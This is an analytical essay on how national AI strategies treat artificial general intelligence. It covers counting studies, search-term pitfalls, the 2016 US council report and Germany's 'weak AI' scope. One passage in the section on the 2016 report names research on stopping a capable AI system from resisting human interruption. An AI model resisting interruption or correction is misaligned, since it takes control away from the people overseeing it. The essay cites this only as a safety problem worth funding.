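# Artificial general intelligence in national AI strategies: where it appears and why it is often left out

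## National AI strategies and the meanings of artificial general intelligence

A national AI strategy sets out a government's goals for artificial intelligence across the country and how it plans to achieve them. Canada published the first in 2017, and somewhere between 80 and 95 countries now have one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build it. Many national strategies nonetheless do not mention it, and governments that do discuss it treat it in quite different ways. How much an omission matters depends on the kind of document and on which words count as a mention.

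### What a strategy is, and what it is not

Definitions of a national AI strategy vary slightly. For the world map in its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the World Bank looked for standalone, government-led frameworks that give a country's vision and action plan for AI, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (2026). *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) requires a document to be strictly about AI and to cover an entire country, but it can be called an "action plan" or a "policy framework". The first requirement excludes a digital strategy with a chapter on AI, and the second excludes Canada's AI strategies for its civil service and for its armed forces. A government could therefore discuss AGI at length in a defence paper without mentioning it in its national AI strategy.

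A ministry usually writes a national AI strategy, though others often contribute. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, published Canada's 2017 strategy. South Africa's communications department published an 86-page draft policy in the government gazette in April 2026, and the minister withdrew it sixteen days later because its reference list contained invented sources. iAfrica reports that a panel of outside experts is now rewriting the text, which goes to cabinet in November and then to public consultation.

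National AI strategies are much alike. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national documents by their goals, approaches and principles. They found support for national research in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68. Building national capacity is a goal in 61, becoming an AI leader in 59, human rights in only 23 and national security in 15. The typical strategy, then, is mainly a plan for economic growth and research with an ethics section. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that national security appears so rarely because governments may cover it in separate security strategies. The same could be true of any topic that officials classify as security.

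National AI strategies have no standard duration. Zimbabwe's covers 2026 to 2030, Bulawayo24 reports, but many governments leave a strategy in place until they write another. Egypt adopted one in 2020 and updated it in 2025, while Mauritius adopted its strategy in 2018 and plans to update it in 2026, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*. Canada revised its strategy in 2022 and launched a new one, "AI for All", in June 2026, according to the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies. Gaps of four to eight years are long in this field, so a strategy in force today may well describe the technology of several years ago.

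A strategy also differs from a law, which matters a lot when interpreting an omission. The *AI policy map* (2026), by the economics consultancy Oxera, separates laws, which a legislature enacts, from regulations, which bind people without needing a parliamentary vote. A strategy is normally neither. It tells ministries, investors and researchers what the government intends. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), treats published strategies as evidence of "policy intent rather than actual progress". A statute that omits AGI creates no duties that refer to it, while a strategy that omits AGI lacks only a statement of intent, and the government can still act on AGI.

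An executive order falls between a strategy and a law passed by the legislature. The head of the executive uses it to instruct government agencies. It has legal force without a legislative vote, but a successor can cancel it. On one day in July 2025, the White House released both America's AI Action Plan, a broad strategy covering innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and three executive orders on data centres, exports and government procurement.

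Research plans are narrower. The European Commission's October 2025 strategy for AI in science covers how researchers should use AI. It would fail Faveri and Bhasin's second test of a national strategy because it belongs to one sector and no single country. Advisory reports commit only the experts who sign them. Stanford HAI's list of the main policy events of 2025 includes an example from California. In June, a group commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom warned of "irreversible harms" from AI and proposed safety, transparency and whistleblower rules. In September, Newsom signed a law requiring large developers to disclose their safety protocols. Only the law imposed requirements on anyone outside government. A passage on AGI in an advisory report is therefore weak evidence that the government holds any view of AGI.

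A government can have several of these documents in force at once, and their emphases may differ. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* sorts countries into four types by their AI policy documents. It places the United States in a growth-oriented group based on the 2025 Action Plan, but notes that the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations would have put it in a different group. A claim that a country "ignores AGI" should therefore name the document and its date.

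### From one strategy to more than eighty

China and Finland followed Canada within the year. By December 2020, more than 30 other countries and regions had published similar strategies, according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021). Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries by that month, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 strategies in preparation. The World Bank's more recent count is lower, at more than 80 countries as of June 2026.

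Governments rarely abolish their strategies, so the fall from 95 to "more than 80" almost certainly comes from differences in counting. Faveri and Bhasin include South Africa, which is off the Bank's map after the withdrawal. They list Mexico as having a strategy, while Stanford HAI lists one under development. They list Tunisia's strategy as still in progress, while the OECD lists it as adopted in 2022. Their appendix also names only 93 countries, although the text of their paper gives 95. The total behind any percentage of "all national strategies" is therefore uncertain by ten countries or more.

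National AI strategies are more common in richer countries. In the European Union, 24 of the 27 member states have one, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*. The World Bank found strategies in more than half of high-income economies but in only one of 25 low-income countries, Rwanda. But more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's data.

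The content of the strategies has also changed. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) describes a first wave in 2017 that stressed scientific leadership and industry, a second from 2018 to 2020 that added ethics, jobs and public services, and a third since 2021 with more on risk management. The paper is a preprint that gives its sample size only as "15-20" strategies, so these dates are best treated as a rough guide. Faveri and Bhasin's figures on the age of strategies are firmer. Of their 74 documents, 51 date from 2022 or earlier, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Most of the strategies therefore come from a time when few ministries had a practical reason to think about AI systems that could be used for almost any task.

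### AGI and the words around it

Early national AI strategies dealt mostly with narrow systems. A program that reads chest X-rays and one that plays Go may each outperform specialists, but neither can do the other's task or write a letter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a single system able to do most of the mental work that people do, at least as well as they do it. No definition is generally accepted, and how much work counts as "most" and which people the system should be compared with remain open questions. Policy documents also use half a dozen terms that look like synonyms for AGI but mostly have different meanings.

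The philosopher John Searle used the older term *strong AI* in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. A machine that did every office job without understanding anything would count as AGI on the usual definition, but it would not be strong AI in Searle's sense. In policy papers, "strong AI" mostly means human-like general ability, without Searle's claim about minds, and "weak" or "narrow" AI means systems that solve specific problems.

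*General AI* is usually shorthand for AGI, but the words can also appear together when "general" describes something else. In a strategy that promises "general AI training" for teachers, "general" describes the training, and the phrase has nothing to do with AGI.

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. A system that worked at the level of a competent professional in every occupation would be AGI but would still fall well short of superintelligence. A program that far exceeds people only at Go is neither.

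*General-purpose AI* is mainly a legal term. In the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and its developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The model need not match humans at any of those tasks. A chatbot that drafts emails, translates and writes code qualifies even if it makes frequent mistakes in each. The term is easily confused with "general-purpose technology", which economists use for inventions such as electricity and the steam engine because so many industries can use them. The World Bank applies that label to AI in the overview of its report. The label describes how widely a technology spreads, so it could also apply to narrow AI.

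*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but is not one now. AGI is supposed to be a fixed level of ability, though it is poorly specified. There will be frontier models whether or not anyone ever reaches that level, which makes "frontier AI" a convenient term for governments that want to act on powerful systems without predicting how capable they will become.

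Translation adds to the ambiguity of the term. The usual Chinese expression for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can equally be translated as "general-purpose AI", and an English reader sees only the translator's choice.

### Four ways of treating AGI

A national AI strategy can handle AGI in four ways. It may *name* AGI, discussing it, or strong AI in the sense of human-level general ability, as something that bears on policy. It may *set AGI aside*, mentioning it to explain that the strategy will not deal with it. It may *replace* AGI, discussing advanced general systems under another term such as frontier AI. Or it may be *silent*, using neither AGI nor a substitute.

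Strategies that give AGI the first treatment may name it as a risk, a goal or both. A government that lists loss of control over AGI among its long-term dangers has named it as a risk, and one that funds a laboratory to develop it has named it as a goal. The same document can do both, since a government may want the technology and fear it. Occasionally a strategy only defines AGI in a glossary, which counts as a mention but tells the reader very little about policy in either direction.

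Sorting strategies into these categories requires reading them, because a word search cannot reliably tell the categories apart. A search for "artificial general intelligence" finds both strategies that take up AGI and those that mention it only to set it aside. It returns neither strategies that use another term instead nor those that don't address the subject, though one government may have built a safety programme around frontier models while another wrote about crop yields and tax collection.

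Telling whether a strategy has replaced "AGI" with another term takes the most judgement. "Generative AI" refers to systems that produce text or images, whether or not they have general ability, so a strategy that discusses only generative AI does not address AGI. "General-purpose AI" stands in for AGI, or for something on the way to it, when the passage concerns what increasingly capable models might do, but not when it concerns office software.

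Showing that a strategy does not mention AGI requires searching the document itself for AGI and all related terms, in the original language where possible. Other researchers' summaries are not enough. For example, Faveri and Bhasin built their codebook from patterns they found while reading the strategies, and it has no code for AGI. That is consistent with AGI being rare as a goal or principle, but they were not looking for it, and they could easily have put a paragraph on AGI from a section about long-term risks under their code for emerging challenges.

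### Stated and inferred reasons

A national AI strategy that never mentions AGI gives no reason for the omission, unlike many that explicitly set AGI aside. Any explanation has to come from elsewhere, usually from an analyst who already has a theory about why governments neglect AGI. Yet very different causes can lead to the same omission. Officials may have judged AGI to be decades away, tried to define it and given up, or seen no use for it in a plan about hospitals and farms. A minister may have removed a paragraph about it. When strategies were being drafted in 2018, perhaps nobody raised the subject.

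Some strategies may also omit AGI without anyone having decided to leave it out. Faveri and Bhasin found that African strategies follow the African Union's continental strategy very closely, and they suggest that governments with few AI policy staff use it as a template. Stanford HAI likewise attributes part of the recent growth in strategies to technical assistance and the spread of policies between countries. A ministry that copies the structure of another strategy also copies its omissions. South Africa's invented references, which iAfrica thinks most plausibly came from an AI tool, show that the text of an official document doesn't always reflect somebody's considered view, and an omission is even less likely to reflect one.

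Stated reasons for leaving AGI out of a strategy can be excuses. "There is no agreed definition" is more comfortable for a ministry to write than "we think this is science fiction" or "we don't want to alarm investors". But people can at least check whether a stated reason is wrong. If a government writes that it left AGI out because the technology is far off, outsiders can compare that judgement with the forecasts of the time and see whether the next edition changes when the forecasts do. An inferred reason doesn't commit the government to anything, and the government can disown it without changing its strategy. Inference still has some use, particularly where several documents from one government support the same explanation, or where drafters have spoken in public about what they cut. Without such evidence, a strategy that omits AGI gives hardly any indication of why.

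## How often AGI appears in strategy documents

There does not seem to be a reliable count of how many national AI strategies mention AGI. The closest study is a working paper from the Athens University of Economics and Business. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examined official AI documents from eleven countries, the EU and several other international bodies, and reported that none of them addresses AGI. Other researchers have analysed many more strategies, but for other purposes. The Athens finding is therefore the main direct evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds, largely because of the documents the paper examined.

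### The Athens study

The eleven countries are Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the UK and the US. Koundouri and colleagues chose them because their documents were freely available online. They added the EU's AI Act, the African Union's continental strategy, the Council of Europe's AI convention, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two declarations by the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum.

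They then counted ten keywords in these texts: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, ethic and explainable. For each country, they divided each keyword's count by the total number of words. "Risk" makes up 0.885% of the Australian text and 0.742% of the British one, but only 0.053% of the Norwegian and 0.046% of the Chinese. South Africa has the highest national figure for "ethic", at 0.528%, while Canada's is zero. They also read the documents to compare how governments handle auditing, public participation and gaps in the law, among other things.

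The paper's abstract says that none of the countries' official documents addresses AGI, while its conclusion says that the term does not appear in any of the laws examined. These claims aren't equivalent. If a document discussed machines with human-like general ability without using the term "AGI", the second claim would be true and the first false.

Koundouri and colleagues suggest two explanations for the absence. Lawmakers may believe that existing laws are adequate for AGI, or they may think that special laws will be necessary only once somebody has built AGI and a state or company has officially acknowledged it. The researchers present both explanations as guesses ("might imply") and did not interview any officials or cite any statement by a legislature. The second explanation also assumes that people would recognise AGI when it arrived, which is doubtful because it has no agreed definition.

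The paper's introduction describes AGI as AI with general cognitive capabilities comparable to or beyond human intelligence, but acknowledges that no consistent operational definition exists and that the study did not account for this. It concludes that it is difficult to determine whether current policies deal with AGI adequately. The lack of a definition is a serious problem for the broad claim that no government addresses AGI, because somebody has to decide which passages would count. It matters less for a search for the exact term, which needs no definition.

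In the other half of the study, Koundouri and colleagues took 1,639 papers on AI and law and 1,015 on AGI from OpenAlex, a database of scientific literature, and found that publications in both fields rose sharply after 2015. Papers on AI and law are growing faster, and the US, China, Russia and the UK lead in both fields. The researchers find this encouraging and hope that lawmakers will be able to keep up with AGI. I put little weight on that inference, because a paper on AI and law may well be about self-driving cars or copyright, and academic output is at best an indirect cause of legislation. The growth rates also come from fitting a fifth-degree polynomial to ten annual figures for AI law and a fourth-degree one to ten for AGI, and curves that flexible will closely fit almost any ten points.

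### What the Athens sample contains

AGI was not among the ten keywords, so the frequency table has no column for it. Koundouri and colleagues do not explain how they searched for the term, whether they also tried "general AI" or "strong AI", or which language they searched in. They may well have searched carefully, but readers cannot check this from the published table.

Russia is missing from that table without explanation. The appendix does list Russian documents: Presidential Decree 490, which established the national AI strategy; Decree 124, which amended it; a code of ethics; and two federal laws on experimental legal regimes. Decree 490 complicates the finding because Russia's strategy refers to universal or "strong" AI as something to develop. A search for "AGI" in the Russian text would find nothing, but by most people's standards the strategy does address the subject. The only mention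 of AGI in the country-by-country comparison is in the Russian entry, which lists "No comprehensive AGI law" among the gaps. The equivalent entries for South Africa and the US use "AI law", so this may be a typing error.

For the UK, the paper covers the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which had only reached its first reading in the House of Lords. It omits the National AI Strategy of 2021, which does name AGI. The paper's finding can therefore be correct for those two documents and still give the wrong impression of British policy.

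The American sample has a similar problem. It contains only two memoranda, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. Agency procurement rules are unlikely to include a view on AGI. The study also predates the AI Action Plan that the White House released that July. The Chinese sample includes rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and AI weather services, but not the 2017 national development plan. The Indian sample includes the Information Technology Act of 2000, which is older than every national AI strategy.

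The sample plausibly includes a national strategy, as Faveri and Bhasin define it, for six of the eleven countries: Norway, India, Russia, South Africa, Canada and the UK. For Australia, China, Israel, Japan and the US, it contains regulations, guidance, proposals and similar documents instead, so the study gives almost no information about whether their national strategies mention AGI.

The word counts also appear not to cover everything in the appendix. All the figures in China's row are multiples of about 0.046%, as one would expect from a single text of roughly 2,150 words in which "risk" appeared once. Four sets of regulations would almost certainly be longer. The UK count, by contrast, may include a document that the appendix does not list. "Trustworthiness" accounts for 0.002% of the British text, and even a single occurrence could round to that figure only in a text of at least 40,000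 words, which seems too long for an action plan and a short bill. These are inferences from rounded percentages, and there could be an innocent explanation, but the possible discrepancies matter because a claim that a term appears nowhere depends on which texts were searched.

The Athens study is probably right that binding rules and official guidance rarely use the term "AGI", but it doesn't show that national strategies ignore the subject.

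### Larger studies without a category for AGI

Faveri and Bhasin's analysis of 74 national strategies is the largest recent one. Its codebook has 22 broad codes and 62 specific ones, some as narrow as funding innovation competitions or attracting international AI talent, but none for AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

If a third of governments had made AGI a main goal, the two people who read all 74 documents would probably have noticed and created a code for it. But they could easily have left AGI unrecorded if it appeared in only a single paragraph in each of ten strategies.

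Singh, Shehu and colleagues at George Mason University (2023) analyzed AI strategy documents without choosing categories in advance. For the *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, published with the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, they collected 54 national plans and a larger set of documents from ministries and commissions. The total is 213 in the report's summary but 221 in its methods section. The team used latent Dirichlet allocation, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur together across documents. The researchers choose how many groups, or topics, the model produces, and then interpret each one from its most probable words.

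Singh and colleagues found topics that were mostly about government programmes, economic development, data and regulation. In the ministry-level documents alone, the five main topics were data and governance, education and training, the economy, contracts and liability, and transport. They list the ten most probable words for each of twenty topics across their three analyses, and neither AGI nor any of its usual synonyms is among those 200 words.

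That result was almost inevitable, because topic models pick up themes that recur throughout a collection. A 100-word paragraph on AGI in a 15,000-word strategy would be less than 1% of the text, and the model would almost certainly group it into a broader topic on research or risk. The method can show that Greece and Cyprus use similar vocabulary about digitisation and tourism, but it is poorly suited to finding a rare subject. The collection also ends in mid-2023, before many governments had revised their plans in response to generative AI.

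Smaller studies have similar limits. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* coded each plan for five outcomes: research, data, algorithmic ethics, governance and the use of AI in public services. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Desouza, 2023) describes research that rated strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes, including data management and capacity development. Azin and Zandhessami identified twelve strategic objectives and grouped them under economic transformation, societal applications, governance and global positioning. AGI is not among Brookings' five outcomes or Azin and Zandhessami's four groups.

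Researchers' findings depend heavily on why they read the strategies. Global Partners Digital (2021) reviewed them for how governments had incorporated human rights, and *Good AI for Good* (2022) examined the Nordic strategies for their treatment of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African AI policy, comes closer to AGI because it includes a rating for safety. It finds that governments' engagement with AI safety is uneven and mostly concerns near-term risks. But the rating combines ethics, governance and risk management, so a country could score well on data protection alone.

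Studies that code the same topic can get very different results. Azin and Zandhessami report national security as an objective in 45% of the strategies they studied, while Faveri and Bhasin found it as a goal in 15 of 74, or 20%. The gap probably comes partly from the samples, since Azin and Zandhessami covered at most twenty or so strategies, and partly from what each team counted as a mention. AGI would be harder to code consistently than national security because people disagree about what the term means.

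*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) may offer a better way to measure how fully strategies cover AGI. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other AI documents from 1 to 3 on how fully each covers 24 types of risk. Good coverage requires clear and specific references to the risk and at least several sentences of description. A scale like this would distinguish a strategy with a section on AGI from one that only lists it in a glossary. It would have to be extended, though, because a taxonomy of risks would miss strategies that mention AGI only as something the government wants to build.

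The choice of documents matters at least as much as the coding. In *Strategic AI Governance*, Tjondronegoro (2024) analysed the strategies of fourteen leading countries. Seven of these are also in the Athens sample, but the two studies share no documents for those seven.

| Country | Koundouri and colleagues | Tjondronegoro |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Proposed guardrails and a consultation on responsible AI | AI Action Plan (2021) |
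| Canada | Guide to a proposed AI law (2022) and the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | Report by the Information and Communications Technology Council (2021) |
| China | Rules on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and weather services | Next-Generation AI Development Plan (2017) |
| India | National strategy (2018) and several data and internet laws | *Responsible AI* (2021) |
| Japan | Interim report and AI bill (2025) | *AI for Everyone* (2019) |
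| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan and a Lords bill (2025) | National AI Strategy (2021) |
| United States | Two memoranda on federal use and purchasing (2025) | National AI R&D Strategic Plan (2019) |

Both lists are defensible, since Koundouri and colleagues wanted recent law and policy, while Tjondronegoro wanted each country's main strategy. But two researchers who each searched a different list for AGI could reach opposite answers for the UK without making a mistake.

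### How search terms change the count

Neither the Athens team nor the authors of the larger studies report how their results would change with different search terms. A small invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that five governments have each published a strategy, and that each strategy has one potentially relevant sentence:

- Strategy A: "The government takes the long-term risks of AGI seriously."
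- Strategy B: "Every teacher will receive general AI training."
- Strategy C: "This strategy deals with weak AI and leaves strong AI aside."
- Strategy D: "Machines may one day reach human-level ability at most tasks."
- Strategy E, in Chinese: a promise to fund research on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual expression for AGI.

A researcher starts with "AGI" and adds one term at a time.

| Search terms | Strategies found | Total found | Genuine mentions |
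|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI" | A | 1 | 1 |
| plus "general AI" | A, B | 2 | 1 |
| plus "strong AI" | A, B, C | 3 | 2 |
| plus "human-level" | A, B, C, D | 4 | 3 |
| plus the Chinese term | A, B, C, D, E | 5 | 4 |

With more search terms, the share of strategies that appear to mention AGI rises from 20% to 100%, but the correct figure is 80%. Adding "general AI" makes the result less accurate because the only new match is about training for teachers. Among the four genuine mentions, Strategy A treats AGI as a risk, Strategy C sets it aside, and Strategy E makes it a goal.

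Governments use different terms for AGI. Germany's strategy distinguishes between "strong" and "weak" AI, and the 2016 White House report discussed "General AI". A search for "AGI" alone could miss either document.

Search settings also affect the results. A search for "AGI" that ignores capitalization and matches parts of words will also find "agile", "managing" and "encouraging", which are common in government documents. A search for the exact phrase "artificial general intelligence" may miss cases where a line break splits the phrase. A match in a bibliography shows only that the drafters cited something with AGI in its title.

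The Athens table seems to contain an error of this sort. The figure for "trustworthiness" is zero or nearly zero in every country, and Koundouri and colleagues conclude that it attracts little interest at the national level. Yet Singh and colleagues found "trustworthy" among the ten most probable words in a topic common in Chinese and South Korean documents, and again in the topic most closely associated with the EU. The two studies used different documents, but the simplest explanation is that governments write "trustworthy AI" far more often than "trustworthiness", so counting only the second form made a popular idea look unpopular.

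Language creates a larger gap. Faveri and Bhasin say they left out eleven strategies that were not in English, but their appendix marks twenty countries' strategies as written in another language, including those of Austria, Chile, Indonesia, Switzerland and Taiwan. *Good AI for Good* excluded China because it found no suitable national strategy in English. Such exclusions are understandable in a study of research funding or ethics, where the missing countries may resemble the rest. They are more serious in a study of AGI, because one or two strategies that make AGI a national goal could be the most important in the world.

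Singh and colleagues kept the foreign-language documents and translated them with Google Translate and other software, which introduces a different kind of error. One of the ten most probable words in their Latin American topic is "axis", which they trace to a machine translation of the Spanish *ejes*, meaning objectives in this context. That error is unlikely to mislead anyone, but a similar mistake with AGI would be much harder to spot because the Chinese term is ambiguous. If the translator of Strategy E chose "general-purpose AI", an English search for AGI would miss it. If the original sentence was about software that can do many office tasks, the researcher who searched in Chinese would have wrongly counted it as a mention of AGI.

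A proper count would need the current strategy of every country that has one, and readers who know each language to check the matches. It would also need to keep older editions separate, since a government can add AGI in one edition and drop it in the next. The work would be tedious but not especially difficult, and these researchers have already archived much of the material.

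## Leaving AGI out because it seems far off

A government that expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to write about it in a plan that ends in 2030. Ministries plan for a fixed number of years because they have to attach budgets and deadlines to their measures. Officials who expect AGI to arrive after that period conclude that the plan needs no measures for it, and that a later edition can cover it if necessary.

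Leaving AGI out of a strategy because it seems far off is sensible to a point, and governments treat many other distant possibilities the same way. But officials can get the date wrong or treat a small probability as zero. Some preparations take so long that they would have to begin during the period the strategy covers, even if AGI arrived after it. Leaving AGI to a later edition works only if somebody notices in time that the expected date has moved.

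### The American report of 2016

The clearest official statement of this view is in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, wrote the report for the Obama administration after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. The report's usual term for AGI is "General AI".

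In the cover letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match the general intelligence of humans in the next 20 years, or by October 2036. The council expected general AI to take "at least decades" and described this as the consensus among private-sector experts. It wrote that decades of attempts to build general AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy".

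That conclusion applies only to superintelligence. A system that merely matched people at most office work would still transform the labour market, and a government could worry a great deal about that even if it dismissed the fear of runaway machines.

The council also argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address the security, privacy and safety problems AI was already causing, while funding research on longer-term capabilities. If that is right, misjudging when AGI will arrive would do little harm, because the government would be following the right policies anyway. But the argument covers only the near to medium term, and the council did not explain how officials would know when that period had ended.

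The evidence on timing was more mixed than the cover letter suggests. A footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to "centuries from now", and 2030 was only 14 years away. The council also cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Those respondents would probably not have called it very unlikely by 2036.

The council had good reasons to distrust such surveys, though. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. One review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most placed general AI within the next 20 years, regardless of when they were made. Another found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than chance. The failed predictions are a reason to doubt claims that AGI is close,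 but the poor record of long-range forecasts is also a reason to doubt confident claims that it will not arrive within 20 years.

Some professional associations shared the officials' scepticism. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reprints extracts from the public comments. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI, and the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group called it decades away and possibly unachievable. By contrast, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed four safety problems that they considered ready for funding, including how to stop a capable system from resisting human interruption. Despite the officials' scepticism, MIRI called the council's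 report "very promising", largely because it recommended investing in research on long-term capabilities.

MIRI also quotes an interview President Obama gave to *Wired* at about the same time. He saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would indicate general intelligence was approaching. If people could see it coming over "three decades, five decades", he said, later generations would be able to work out what to do. Such a warning would make it much safer to leave AGI to them.

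The council tried to provide one. It had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching, and they gave three kinds of answer:

- One system handles a wider range of loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person.
- A single method replaces several that researchers previously needed for different kinds of problem.
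- Researchers solve a particular technical challenge, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The council's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

The council recommended that its AI subcommittee monitor these milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government watch for them in other countries, and that companies say when they expected to reach one. Reaching one milestone would not have shown that AGI was near, but it would have given officials a reason to reconsider the "at least decades" estimate and the decision to set AGI aside. A single language model can now do everything in the translation example, while household robots have advanced more slowly.

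### Two replies to the council

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, agreed with the council about the long term. In his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), he wrote that the report "wisely ignores" the singularity, the idea that machines will overtake and supplant humans. He found progress towards AGI disappointing and saw no sign of improvement in the foreseeable future.

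Bundy complained about nearer problems. He thought AI would disrupt work faster than society could adjust and, at least at first, destroy many more jobs than it created. A period of mass unemployment might follow. He also wanted the government to explain the difference between narrow and general AI to the public. People assume that a machine that is world-class at Go could at least cope with driving a car, because no animal or person has such lopsided abilities. Bundy thought a sensible debate about the singularity was impossible until people understood the difference.

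If narrow systems alone can cause mass unemployment, as he believes, a government that expects AGI to be decades away could still face enormous changes within its planning period.

In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, objected to the council's remark that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He argued that minds have a physical basis, so technology will inevitably produce artificial brains as good as human ones and then better. This argument supports the claim that AGI is possible but is almost no help in predicting when it will arrive, so a drafter who accepted all of it could still leave AGI out of a ten-year plan.

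Hibbard made a stronger case against the claim that the same policies are right either way. He thought that underestimating AI had led the council to recommend too little transparency. The council wanted openness about how federally funded state and local systems made decisions. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful ones, much as governments already do for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These are near-term policies, but their appeal depends on how seriously one takes AGI. They would seem excessive to somebody who expects AI to have about the effect of the smartphone, but perhaps modest to somebody who expects it to do every job better than people.

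Hibbard also suspected that officials had knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, but he gave no evidence for this.

The idea of policies that work in any case has lasted. *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers twenty measures meant to make sense in all five of its scenarios for AI. They include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattack, and funding basic safety research. The length of the list gives some support to the council's claim of a large overlap. But drafters have to think about a world with AGI to find out which measures suit it, and they have no occasion to do so if their plan leaves AGI out.

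### Germany's "weak" approach

Germany also set AGI aside, but with much less explanation. The federal government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) distinguishes "strong" from "weak" AI and covers only the "weak" approach, under which it lists five fields: automated proofs, expert systems, pattern recognition, robotics and human-machine interaction.

The German government may have chosen weak AI because it thought strong AI was too far away, but this is a fairly weak inference. Its funding commitments ran to 2025, and even the earliest date in the American council's range of expert opinion was 2030. But the definition gives no reason for choosing weak AI and mentions no dates, and the foreword even calls for anticipating future developments, including opportunities and risks, as far as possible. Officials may instead have thought weak AI more useful to German manufacturers, or wanted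 a definition that matched existing research programmes.

The limit also excluded less than it seems to. It left out a level of ability, but the German government was still funding research that might lead to it. The list includes machine learning under pattern recognition, and language understanding under interaction between people and machines. The general-purpose models that companies now describe as steps towards AGI came out of those fields.

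In its update two years later, the German Federal Government (2020) kept the restriction to weak AI through a footnote at the start of the introduction, which refers readers to the 2018 strategy for the definition of AI. The English text of the update never uses the terms AGI, strong AI, weak AI or superintelligence. Someone who searched only the update would therefore classify it as silent on AGI and miss that the government had set it aside.

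The German government was watching for different things from the American council. The update's section on monitoring AI lists indicators of how much businesses and universities use AI, how many papers German researchers publish and what the public thinks. One study found that only about 6% of the companies surveyed used AI. That is useful for a policy on adoption, but none of the listed indicators would show whether AI systems were becoming more general. If the government did leave out strong AI because it was distant, it could not have used these indicators to tell whether strong AI was getting closer.

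Germany's wording does not show what other European governments were thinking. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, looks at Europe more broadly. It concludes that the strategies of the EU and its member states do not yet match the potential stakes of AGI, and that awareness of frontier AI varies a lot between governments. This is an outside judgement about how well the strategies prepare for AGI, and it does not show that drafters left AGI out because it seemed far off.

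### How the expected date has moved

On 20 May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when governments negotiated the current EU budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She said the Commission now expected this to happen in 2026.

Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible EU budget. The current one runs from 2021 to 2027 and was designed in 2019 and 2020. Its designers allocated 90% of the money from the start, and less than 4% was flexible. A planner who expected human-like reasoning from AI around 2050 had no reason to reserve money for it before 2027. Von der Leyen said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. She wanted more money left uncommitted, for AI as well as for floods and other emergencies, but did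 not propose a budget line for AGI.

She cited no document for the 2050 date, so it is a politician's summary of what people in Brussels believed and may not have been a formal assumption in anyone's calculations. "Approach human reasoning" is also a looser standard than AGI.

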